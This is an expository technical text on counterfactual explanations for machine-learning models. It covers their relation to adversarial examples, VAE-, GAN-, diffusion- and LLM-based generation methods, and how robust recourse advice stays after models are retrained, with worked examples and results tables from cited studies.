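A search for the nearest input with a different prediction can end at an input that fools the model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a postal service that uses software to read handwritten digits. Random dots around a 0 can make the software read a 5, although any clerk would see a 0. The dotted image is close to the original and gets the desired prediction, so it is a valid counterfactual. But it is also an adversarial example, and it doesn't show which pen strokes the software uses to tell a 0 from a 5.

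Researchers add generative models to the search to prevent this. If the search can return only images from a generator trained on clean digits, it should not be able to return the dotted image.

### Two names for a similar search

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the search proposed by Wachter and colleagues with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They assumed that the model's score is roughly linear near the applicant, so that $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, and that the model approves once the score reaches 0. DeepFool then changes the input by

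$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of income and by 4 for each unit of savings, and a refused applicant scores −5. DeepFool adds 5/25 × (3, 4), or 0.6 units of income and 0.8 of savings, which brings the score exactly to 0.

With a target score of 0 and a weight $\lambda$ on squared distance, the counterfactual search changes the input by

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

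The search moves in the same direction as DeepFool. With $\lambda = 25$ it goes only half as far and the bank still refuses, but as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the result approaches DeepFool's. The paper gives a positive $\lambda$ at which the two are supposed to coincide, but by its own formula any positive value falls short of the target, so they coincide only in the limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack also moves along $w$ and reaches the same point for a suitable value of its own constant.

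This equivalence is to be expected, because a straight boundary has only one nearest point in straight-line distance, and any method that looks for that point will find it. If we instead measure distance by adding up the absolute changes, the answer is different, and the smallest change is to raise savings by 1.25 units and leave income alone.

C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method described below, and an attack called NAE (natural adversarial example) both encode an input, alter the code, decode it and check whether the prediction has changed. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two solve the same problem if they use the same generator and encoder and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. In practice, however, C-CHVAE uses a VAE and NAE uses a GAN.

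They also ran all five methods on real data. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method changed them, then calculated the correlation between the methods' rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order. The table shows the average correlations for neural networks trained on the Adult census data and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants.

| Attack | Nearest-input search, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult | Nearest-input search, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS |
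|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NAE | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Counterfactuals made with a generator are less like ordinary attacks than those made without one, but they are almost identical to attacks that also use a generator. Part of the similarity comes from the set-up, which let every method change every feature. If a bank ruled out changes to age or race, its counterfactuals would look less like attacks. The correlations also compare only which features change most, so they don't show that any of the new predictions were wrong.

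### What makes an example adversarial

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the inputs mean to people. A bank can explain a decision by telling an applicant to earn £5,000 more, but a list of 300 altered pixels explains nothing. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret their hidden layers.

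Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. On his definition, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. An image classifier that always gave the correct label would therefore have no adversarial examples, though it would still have counterfactuals, such as an image of a 9 that resembles a given 3. He also points out that researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images without interpreting hidden layers, and adversarial examples for tabular data.

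His definition explains why the same search produces more adversarial examples for images than for tables. A small image of a digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and nearly all combinations of pixel values look like nothing recognizable. Training images of different digits are far apart, so a nearby image with a different label probably lies in a region with no training data, where the classifier is unreliable. A loan application has far fewer features, with simpler relations between them, and analysts often choose distance measures that favor changing only a few features.

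Misclassification is harder to judge in lending, because nobody knows whether an applicant who doesn't exist would have repaid. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does. The false claim doesn't change her chances of repaying, so if they were poor, the model has misclassified her. If she had bought the pets, the application would be truthful and realistic, but the model might still misclassify her.

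A generator can exclude unrealistic inputs but not realistic ones that the model misclassifies. Freiesleben considers realistic but unseen inputs the dangerous kind of adversarial example.

### Searching the codes of a VAE

REVISE, from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, keeps the idea of a step-by-step search but moves it to the VAE's latent space, the space of codes that the decoder turns into inputs. It works as follows:

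1. Train a VAE on the same data as the model.
2. Encode the refused applicant $x$ to get a starting code $z$.
3. Take small gradient steps in $z$ to reduce the following sum, where $G$ is the decoder and $\ell$ penalises an undesired prediction:

$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),1\bigr) + \lambda\, c\bigl(x, G(z)\bigr)$$

4. Stop as soon as the model approves the decoded applicant $G(z)$.

The second term keeps the decoded applicant close to the real one. The stopping rule ensures the desired prediction, provided the search reaches it. REVISE needs the model's gradients, so it can't explain an ordinary ensemble of decision trees.

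Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit card clients who a model predicted would default. The table shows part of the advice for one client. The comparison method, by Ustun and colleagues, uses no generator and works only for linear models.

| Feature | Client | REVISE, neural network | Ustun and colleagues, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bill in six months | 2,240 | 1,549 | no change |
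| Most recent bill | 2,050 | 2,060 | no change |
| Highest payment in six months | 110 | 17 | no change |
| Most recent payment | 80 | 0 | 6,010 |
| Months overdue | 12 | 0.4 | no change |

The method without a generator recommended an enormous payment, which Joshi and colleagues call unrealistic. Its advice was also contradictory, since a payment of 6,010 can't leave the highest payment at 110. Nobody could follow REVISE's advice either. It made the most recent bill larger than the highest bill, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and it suggested paying nothing and having been overdue for less than half a month. One client's case isn't enough to establish how common such errors are, but it shows that training a VAE on realistic clients doesn't ensure realistic output.

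The fractions are also a problem because the bank would have to round 0.4 months to a whole number, and the stopping rule only checked the prediction for the unrounded value. A careful analyst would round first and check the prediction again.

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduces C-CHVAE, which needs only the predictions of the model being explained. It separates the features into free ones and protected ones, such as age. Its VAE learns which free features are typical of people with given protected features. For a refused applicant, C-CHVAE makes random changes to the applicant's code in the VAE, decodes the free features, adds the original protected ones and runs the model on each resulting candidate. It looks for the smallest change to the code that gives the desired prediction.

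C-CHVAE measures distance between codes, so the analyst doesn't have to define a distance between occupations such as nurse and electrician. The analyst relies on the VAE to place similar people close together. The method can use many kinds of autoencoder. *TABCF* (2024), a later method for tabular data, uses a VAE built on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

The C-CHVAE paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues also proposes measuring a counterfactual's difficulty by adding up how many percentiles a person must move on each feature. In a made-up example, a 22-year-old without a degree could reduce her credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and increase her savings from $200 to $600. Each change moves her 20 percentiles, for a total of 40. Raising her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reducing her other loans from five to two would move her a total of 75 percentiles.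 In the paper's experiments, more realistic counterfactuals, which stayed close to the data, tended to be more difficult to achieve.

### Training a VAE to give the answer directly

REVISE and C-CHVAE train the VAE once but search again for every applicant. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained a VAE to output the counterfactual itself. The encoder and decoder both receive the desired prediction as an extra input. In place of the usual reward for reconstructing the original, training minimises

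$$\text{distance}(x, x') + \lambda\,\text{hinge}\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr) + \text{KL}$$

The hinge term penalises a counterfactual unless the model scores the desired class higher than any other by a chosen margin. The KL term keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, as in an ordinary VAE. The model being explained stays fixed, but training needs its gradients.

Without a search, the method has no stopping rule to ensure the desired prediction, and the hinge term only makes it likely. Validity was close to 100 percent in all the tabular tests, though Mahajan and colleagues had chosen settings that gave over 90 percent on validation data. A bank would still need to run its model on each counterfactual to check that it gets the desired prediction, which takes almost no time.

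Mahajan and colleagues timed their method on images of handwritten digits. Training took 173 seconds, and each counterfactual then took 0.033 seconds. Six versions of a method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which searches separately for every image, took between 2.05 and 13.06 seconds per image. Including training, Mahajan and colleagues' method takes less total time than the fastest version after 86 images and less than the slowest after 14. The times for the six versions came from Van Looveren and Klaise's own paper, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. On the Adult data, Mahajan and colleagues ran both their method and CEM, a search-based method, and theirs took less total time after about 40 people.

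Their digits also scored better on IM1, the realism measure based on two autoencoders, where lower is better. They averaged 1.07, compared with 1.20 to 1.56 for the other methods. Their score on a related measure, IM2, was about a tenth of the next best method's. IM2 divides by roughly the overall brightness of the image, so a method can improve its score by producing brighter digits. Mahajan and colleagues point out this weakness and say they can't tell why their result was so much better.

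### GANs and diffusion models

VAE methods dominate the work on tables, while much of the work with GANs and diffusion models concerns images. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2024 overview, describe one GAN method that limits changes to part of an image. It first finds a code for the original image. A generator that takes the desired class as an input then produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, a modified image $\tilde{x}$ and a mask $m$ that marks where to make changes. The final counterfactual blends the original with the modified image:

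$$x' = m\,\tilde{x} + (1-m)\,x$$

Where the mask is 0, every pixel of the original survives. For a chest X-ray, the mask might cover one patch of a lung.

The discriminator rewards images that look real, but this alone doesn't ensure that the classifier being explained assigns them to the requested class. A generator can draw a convincing 5 that the classifier labels a 6. Some GAN methods add validity constraints during training, and one uses an outside classifier as the discriminator. The analyst should still check the classifier's prediction on the blended image, since blending can change it.

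GAN training is often unstable and can lead to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Someone who asks for several counterfactuals may then get near-copies of the same one.

A diffusion method can leave its generator unaware of the classifier. The analyst trains a diffusion model on ordinary images and brings in the classifier only when making a counterfactual. At each step from noise towards a clean image, two forces act on the picture:

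$$\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term on the right comes from the diffusion model and makes the image more realistic. The second comes from the classifier and makes the desired class $y$ more likely. Starting from a partly noised copy of the original image rather than pure noise preserves some of the original's content.

Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier is difficult because the classifier learned from clean images, while most diffusion steps involve noisy ones. DiME, one of the methods in the overview by Kirilenko and colleagues, denoises the current image over several steps before computing the classifier's gradient. If it ran all the remaining steps each time, a 50-step process would need 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 extra passes through the diffusion network for one image. Another method, DVCE, estimates the clean image in a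 single step, which is faster but less exact.

Guidance doesn't guarantee the desired prediction either, so the analyst has to check the final image and perhaps try again with stronger guidance from the classifier. Guidance that is too strong can produce an adversarial example, because it follows the same classifier gradient that an attacker would use. DVCE reduces this risk by using a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. A hospital whose own classifier lacks such training would have to add a second one, and the counterfactual would then partly reflect a classifier that the hospital doesn't use for its predictions.

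### Text rewritten by a language model

Replacing words one at a time often produces nonsense, so counterfactuals for text also need a model of language. A large language model can rewrite a passage without further training. Suppose a classifier rates the film review "The plot is slow, but the acting is superb" as positive. We ask a language model for a negative version with as few changes as possible and get "The plot is slow, and the acting is wooden." We then run the classifier on the new sentence. If the classifier still returns "positive", we ask the language model for another version.

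Only that check ensures validity. The language model has no access to the inside of the classifier and relies on general patterns in how people write negative reviews, so its rewrites may miss the classifier's quirks. If our classifier reacted mainly to the word "but", the rewrite would still change the prediction, and readers would naturally assume that "wooden" was responsible. We would discover the quirk only by making the two changes separately and finding that "The plot is slow, and the acting is superb" is also classified as negative.

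Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that language models could also tell users why a change leads to a different outcome. In our example, their explanation would probably be that the new review criticises the acting. The review does criticise the acting, but that is not why the classifier's prediction changed.

### Comparisons with and without a generator

Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022) compared two versions of FACE, which returns an existing person and needs no generator, with four methods that use autoencoders in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*. DEAR is their own method. CLUE uses a VAE to search for inputs the model is certain about. The table shows the percentage of people for whom each method found a valid counterfactual.

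| Method | Generator | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, neural network | COMPAS, logistic regression | COMPAS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | yes | 35 | 100 | 63 | 99 |
| C-CHVAE | yes | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CLUE | yes | 38 | 100 | 0 | 21 |
| FACE, nearest neighbours | no | 99 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| FACE, fixed radius | no | 74 | 99 | 99 | 39 |
| DEAR | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

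On a third dataset, of about 150,000 borrowers, every method succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, so using a generator doesn't by itself determine how often a method succeeds. With logistic regression on Adult, REVISE found no explanation for about two-thirds of people, while one version of FACE found one for nearly everyone. On COMPAS with a neural network, FACE did much worse than REVISE. CLUE may fail because it searches for an input the model is certain about, and that can be one the model is certain to refuse.

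FACE usually required the largest changes, because it has to follow a chain of real people to someone with the desired prediction. DEAR's median changes were up to about half the size of those from the other generator methods. As with the SHAP benchmarks, the developers of one of the methods ran the comparison.

The researchers also recorded how often each method changed sex or race on the Adult and COMPAS data. FACE did so for 29 to 41 percent of people and C-CHVAE for 7 to 32 percent, compared with at most 1 percent for DEAR. The higher rates seem avoidable. A bank could let FACE consider only people of the same sex and race as the applicant, though this would leave fewer candidates. C-CHVAE's design allows protected features to be held fixed, so the benchmark probably didn't use that option.

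The comparison measured realism as the share of a counterfactual's nearest neighbours that have the desired prediction. DEAR scored between 0.70 and 1.00, FACE between 0.57 and 1.00, and C-CHVAE between 0.24 and 1.00. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a counterfactual applicant with an income of £10 million would get a perfect score if the richest real applicants had all got loans.

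These tests used small models and familiar datasets, and did not cover images or text. Kirilenko and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field still had no universal benchmark, and that scoring well on the usual measures doesn't reliably improve people's trust or understanding.

### Combinations missing from the data

Suppose a bank approves anyone with savings and ignores whether they have a job. In its records, everyone with savings also has a job, so the only combinations of (job, savings) are (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). One refused applicant has neither.

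The nearest counterfactual is (0,1), savings alone. The bank's records contain no such applicant, so a VAE trained on them will rarely produce one, and a search through its latent codes will probably end at (1,1), a job and savings. The applicant is then told they need both, and spends months looking for a job they don't need for approval.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why savings without a job are missing from the records. If most people need a job in order to save, (1,1) may be the more practical advice. But a retired person with an inheritance could have savings and no job. Perhaps such people used a different bank, or the bank refused them under earlier rules and kept no record. A generator learns only that a combination is absent, so it treats a retired saver the same way as a never-married husband, who can't exist.

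Missing data can also stop a search altogether. By the chain rule, the gradient that REVISE follows is

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x f$$

where the matrix $J$ records how each feature of the decoded person responds to each part of the code. Suppose that small changes to the code alter the job but leave savings at zero. The bank's model responds only to savings, so the product is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Savings alone would have been enough, but the decoder can't get there from the applicant's code. The DEAR paper by Pawelczyk and colleagues gives a similar explanation for the low success rates of REVISE and C-CHVAE: the data manifold can end before it reaches the decision boundary.

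### Telling the model from the generator

Mahajan and colleagues give counterfactuals for a 41-year-old single man in a manual job, whose race is recorded as "Other". The model predicted that he earned at most $50,000. Two versions of their method produced a total of six counterfactuals, and in all six he was older, married, white and in an office job. CEM, the search-based method, left his race, marital status and type of job unchanged in all three of its counterfactuals.

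The six counterfactuals don't establish that the model discriminates by race, though it may well do so. High earners in the data may mostly be white, married and in office jobs, in which case the decoder could produce all three traits together whenever it is trained to output a high earner. A change of race is stronger evidence when it comes from a nearest-input search, because such a search avoids changes that add distance without affecting the prediction. Freiesleben points out that a counterfactual that is not as close as possible can include a change of gender that has no effect on the prediction.

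The analyst can separate the changes the decision needs from those the generator added by undoing them one at a time and running the model again. In the savings example, the proposed counterfactual is (1,1). Undoing the job change gives (0,1), which the model still approves, so that change came from the generator. Undoing the savings change gives (1,0), which the model rejects. If two features can stand in for each other, undoing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the analyst has to test them together as well. Six changed features give 64 combinations, few enough to test them all with a fast model.

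This test runs the model on (0,1), the kind of unfamiliar input that the generator was supposed to avoid, and a neural network might return almost anything there. Choosing between the test and the generator's proposal is like choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP. The test shows what the program does, while the proposal shows what approved applicants tend to be like.

*Clarity* (2022) trains an image classifier directly on the VAE's codes and reports more realistic counterfactuals than REVISE produces with a classifier trained on pixels. This approach suits someone who is still choosing a classifier, but it doesn't help explain a pixel classifier already in use, because the counterfactuals describe the classifier trained on codes.

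### Direct changes and causal constraints

To address the mixing of changes, DEAR keeps one feature, such as savings, outside the code. The decoder receives the savings figure and a code for everything else. Training penalizes interactions between the two to disentangle them. The search then changes only the savings figure until the model approves, while the decoder adjusts the remaining features to match.

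An explanation from DEAR can therefore distinguish a direct change from the indirect changes that tend to accompany it. For our applicant, savings would be the direct change and the job an indirect one. If the bank passed on this distinction, a retired applicant would know which change to question. The decoder would still add a job, because it was trained on the same records. The DEAR paper also warns against reading the indirect changes as causal effects.

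Mahajan and colleagues argue that realism cannot replace causal knowledge. To show this, they selected people from the Adult data so that high earners tended to be younger than low earners. A method that follows the data will then tend to suggest that low earners become younger. CEM, which uses an autoencoder to stay near the data, met the study's rules on age and education only about 40 percent of the time. The methods with causal constraints did better.

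Their constraints change which counterfactuals count as close. Suppose people save a fifth of their income on average, and a counterfactual raises someone's income from £30,000 to £40,000. An ordinary distance is smallest if savings stay at £6,000. The causal distance compares savings with the £8,000 predicted from the new income, so leaving them unchanged adds a penalty of £2,000. Using the causal distance requires knowing that income affects savings.

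When nobody can write the rules down, the method can learn from people who label counterfactuals as possible or impossible. With 100 labels, nearly 80 percent of the counterfactuals it generated satisfied the rule that age can't fall. The evaluation used written rules as the standard of what was possible, so it didn't test the method on the more varied judgements of real users.

Markou, Tomaras and Kalogeraki (2024), in *A Framework for Feasible Counterfactual Exploration incorporating Causality, Sparsity and Density*, also combined a VAE with causal constraints. On three common datasets, they report counterfactuals that changed few features and satisfied all the constraints they defined. Such constraints can prevent a counterfactual from lowering a person's age or making their highest bill smaller than their latest one, but only if somebody thinks to define them in advance.

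### When a generator is worth using

Counterfactuals for images are hard to produce without a generative model. Individual pixels have no meaning on which an analyst could base constraints, and a plain search easily finds noise that causes the classifier to mislabel the image. An existing image with the desired label avoids this problem and can illustrate the difference between two classes, but it shows a different patient or a different person's handwriting. To see how a particular patient's X-ray would have to change, a hospital needs a model that can generate the altered version. Text is similar, except that a ready-made language model removes the need for training.

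A bank with an ordinary table of loan applicants doesn't need a generator to make counterfactuals. The features have names, so the bank can forbid impossible changes, limit the number of changes and compare the result with real customers. A generator becomes more attractive when the bank has to explain very many decisions, when its features depend on one another in ways that are hard to write down, or when it can't risk revealing a real customer's details. If the bank uses a generator, it should run its lending model on every counterfactual after rounding and undo the changes one at a time before telling an applicant what to do.

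## Tests of counterfactuals after a model or its data changes

Advice such as "earn more and the loan will be approved" assumes the bank will still use the same model when the applicant returns. Banks update their models, as Verma and colleagues warned in their survey, so researchers have tested how often counterfactuals stay valid after an update.

### Why the nearest counterfactual is fragile

Suppose a bank approves anyone with a credit score of at least 50, and an applicant has a score of 40. The nearest counterfactual is a score of 50. If retraining moves the threshold to 52, the bank will refuse the applicant again even after they gain the ten points. Advice to reach 55 would still have worked, but it would have required a gain of 15 points.

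The appropriate margin depends on how far the threshold tends to move. In the table, the change in the threshold is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Advice | Points to gain | Chance that it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 50 | 10 | 50% |
| Reach 52 | 12 | 84% |
| Reach 55 | 15 | 99% |

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) derived a more general version of this trade-off in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. If random changes to the model average out to zero, a counterfactual closer to the original input is at least as likely to fail as one farther away. A search for the nearest counterfactual therefore favours the ones most likely to fail.

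They also derived a formula for linear models. If the boundary moves by $\delta$ against the applicants, the share of counterfactuals that fail is $1-e^{-\rho\delta}$, where $1/\rho$ is the average distance they overshoot the old boundary. A 2-point rise in the threshold invalidates 86 percent of counterfactuals if the average overshoot is 1 point, and 33 percent if it is 5 points. The formula assumes that the search has the same chance of stopping at each step past the boundary. An exact solver always stops at the boundary, so any rise in the threshold would invalidate all its counterfactuals.

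### Four kinds of robustness

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, separates four problems that researchers call robustness:

- Model changes: the bank retrains its model, usually on slightly different data, and the old advice should still work.
- Model multiplicity: several models are about equally accurate on the same data, and the advice should work for all or most of them.
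- Noisy execution: the advice asks for a raise of £5,342.04, the applicant gets slightly less, and this should still be enough.
- Input changes: two nearly identical applicants should get similar advice.

The payslip example illustrates model multiplicity. A model that uses only the job and a model that uses only payslips are equally accurate, but a job without payslips is a valid counterfactual only for the first.

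A method that solves one of these problems may not solve the others. Even for linear models, protecting against model changes is different from protecting against small errors in how people carry out the advice. An applicant can follow the advice exactly and still be rejected because the new model gives less weight to income. Of the 35 methods in the survey, 18 address model changes.

### Issuing counterfactuals, then retraining

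Rawal and colleagues tested counterfactuals on three pairs of real datasets. They trained a model on the first dataset of each pair and found counterfactuals for the people it refused. They then trained a new model of the same type, with the same settings, on the second dataset and counted how many counterfactuals it rejected. The pairs were:

- bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, with about 8,500 people in each year
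- student grades from Jordan (129 students) and Kuwait (122)
- German credit data before and after a correction, with 900 applicants in each version

The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that failed. "Nearest" is the search by Wachter and colleagues. "Actionable" is the method by Ustun and colleagues, which allows only feature values that occur in the data. A dash means the method found no counterfactuals.

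| Model | Bail, nearest | Bail, actionable | Students, nearest | Students, actionable | Credit, nearest | Credit, actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 97 | 66 | 77 | 4 | 8 |
| Random forest | 1 | 0 | 76 | – | 37 | 35 |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 0 | 57 | – | 24 | 8 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 3 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Small neural network | 91 | 19 | 50 | – | – | – |
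| Larger neural network | 0 | 0 | 30 | – | 0 | 0 |

Counterfactuals generated for one model can fail on its replacement even when the replacement is more accurate. On the bail data, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 94 to 95.4 percent, yet nearly all the old model's counterfactuals failed on the new one.

The two linear models often give results close to 0 or 100 percent, probably because their counterfactuals lie just past the decision boundary, so a small shift of the boundary invalidates almost all of them or almost none, depending on its direction. Each result comes from a single pair of datasets, so the table shows that almost all counterfactuals can fail at once but not how often this happens. The student results are the least relevant to a bank, because the datasets are tiny and replacing Jordanian students with Kuwaiti ones is unlike an ordinary update.

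Accounting for causal relationships between features did not solve the problem. Rawal and colleagues also tested a causal method on the credit data. None of its counterfactuals failed with logistic regression, but 96 percent failed with a random forest.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR, which optimises the counterfactual against the worst model in a chosen set:

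$$\arg\min_{x''}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x''),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

Here $w$ holds the model's weights, $\ell$ penalises a refusal, and $c$ is the cost of the change to the input. The set $\Delta$ contains the weight changes the analyst considers possible. In one version, every weight can move by up to a fixed amount. ROAR finds the allowed weight change that most increases the penalty for the current counterfactual, then adjusts the counterfactual to do better under the changed weights. It repeats both steps until the counterfactual converges.

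For example, suppose a bank approves an applicant when $x-1\ge 0$, where $x$ is income in standard deviations above the average. If the weight of 1 and the intercept of −1 can each move by 0.1, the strictest possible model is $0.9x-1.1$. It approves only incomes of at least about 1.22, so a robust counterfactual must reach 1.22 instead of 1. ROAR may recommend a lower income, because it balances the penalty for refusal against how much the applicant must change. For a neural network, ROAR uses a linear approximation from LIME, which adds another source of error.

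Upadhyay and colleagues used the same retraining test on the German credit data, on 2,102 small-business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012, and on data from 649 students at two Portuguese schools. They allowed the model's weights to change by up to 0.1, and measured a counterfactual's cost as the sum of the absolute changes to the input features.

| Data | Model | Nearest: cost | Nearest: still valid | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still valid |
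|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, corrected | logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Business loans, later years | logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students, other school | logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| Credit, corrected | neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Business loans, later years | neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Students, other school | neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

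Before the update, at least 98 percent of the counterfactuals were valid in every case except ROAR with a neural network on the credit data, where 78 percent were valid.

ROAR appears to lower the cost of counterfactuals for business loans with logistic regression, but only because the nearest-input search did badly there. The method by Ustun and colleagues found counterfactuals at an average cost of 1.50, less than half that of either other method, but only 16 percent of them stayed valid after the change. Durability therefore roughly doubled the cost in this case too.

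Later papers report that ROAR requires much larger changes to a person's data. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022), the changes required by ROAR and a related method were up to 10 times as large as those required by the paper's own method, PROBE. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports distances for ROAR up to 30 times those of its own method. With a neural network, ROAR's average distance could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the data. Both papers focus mainly on noisy execution, so their comparisons count the larger changes ROAR requires but don't measure the protection against model changes it provides in return.

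PROBE lets the user choose how much risk of failure to accept. Suppose an applicant's final score differs from their target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. By the same arithmetic as in the first table, someone who accepts a 16 percent risk can aim for 52 instead of 55.

### Counterfactuals with a certificate

ROAR looks for robust counterfactuals without proving that they are robust. RNCE, a method for neural networks by Jiang and colleagues, adds a proof. It certifies a counterfactual $x'$ only if

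$$f_{\theta'}(x')\ge 0.5\quad\text{for every }\theta'\text{ with }\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert_\infty\le\delta$$

where $\theta$ holds all the weights of the current network and $\theta'$ those of a possible future one. In words, every weight may move by up to $\delta$, in any combination, and the network must still approve $x'$. The new network must also have the same architecture.

There are infinitely many such networks, so the proof uses an interval for each parameter. In the income example, the weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the intercept between −1.1 and −0.9. At an income of 1.3, the lowest possible score is 0.9 × 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.07, so the counterfactual passes. At an income of 1.1, the lowest possible score is −0.11, so the counterfactual fails. For a network with several layers, a mathematical solver can search for the lowest possible output.

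A method called APΔS instead tests a counterfactual against a random sample of the allowed changes to the model's weights. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested a version that samples 1,378 changes. If more than 0.5 percent of all allowed changes would invalidate the counterfactual, its chance of remaining valid in every trial would be less than about $0.995^{1378}$, or 0.1 percent. A counterfactual that passes every trial is therefore certified, with 99.9 percent confidence, to remain valid under at least 99.5 percent of such changes.

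Both certificates depend on the size of the allowed change. Kostrzewa and Zięba set RNCE's limit to 0.005 per weight. They then measured how far weights move when a network makes one pass over a small amount of new data. The largest movement in ten such updates was between 0.007 and 0.05, depending on the dataset, so on every dataset RNCE's certificate failed to cover at least one of these minor updates.

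Full retraining can move the weights much further. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained networks from new random starting points on resampled data, the largest movements were between 0.62 and 0.96 on the two datasets they checked. When they raised APΔS's limits to these values, it found no counterfactual in any of 30 attempts. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so a limit wide enough to include both also includes many networks that no sensible training would produce.

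Other guarantees rest on different assumptions about the future model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions guarantees for random forests that account for the randomness of retraining, and guarantees that a set of recommended actions will stay valid across plausible future populations. Every guarantee needs some assumption that limits the future model, because an unrestricted one could give everyone an unfavorable decision.

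### The same counterfactuals against 200 changed models

In most papers on robust methods, the authors chose which updates to test against, often with one new model per dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran the same test on six robust methods. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. These included new random starting points, resampled, added or deleted data, flipped labels, different training settings, different network sizes and small random changes to the weights.

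The table gives results for HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, and for breast cancer diagnoses. "Still valid" is an average over all eight kinds of change and includes only counterfactuals that worked on the original model. Distances can be compared only within a dataset.

| Method | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: distance | Cancer: still valid | Cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
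| Nearest-input search | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 0.487 | 77.1% | 1.097 |
| Nearest existing example | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% | 1.554 |
| ROAR with LIME | 92.7% | 0.477 | 94.9% | 1.232 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% | 1.571 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% | 2.616 |

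Nearly half of the nearest-input counterfactuals on HELOC failed after the updates. Yet even resampling the training data, which had the largest effect on ordinary predictions, changed only 4.9 percent of test predictions on average across the four datasets. Most real applicants are far enough from the decision boundary that a small shift in it doesn't affect them, but a nearest-input search places counterfactuals very close to the boundary. So even if a bank's old and new models agree on 95 percent of applicants, more than 5 percent of its advice may no longer work.

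The small random weight changes that APΔS guards against altered only 0.95 percent of predictions. On the cancer data, 94 percent of its counterfactuals stayed valid after these changes, but only 11 percent did after the model was retrained from a new random starting point. APΔS did much better on HELOC, probably because its limit on the size of weight changes was about six times as large there. Kostrzewa and Zięba had set each dataset's limit based on the small updates described above.

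RobX was the most durable method on all four datasets. It runs the model on random variations of a candidate counterfactual and subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. If the result is too low, it moves the candidate towards a nearby approved person from the training data who passes the same test. BetaRCE trains 32 models on resampled data and searches for a counterfactual that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of such models would approve. RBR guards against shifts in the distribution of data near the decision boundary.

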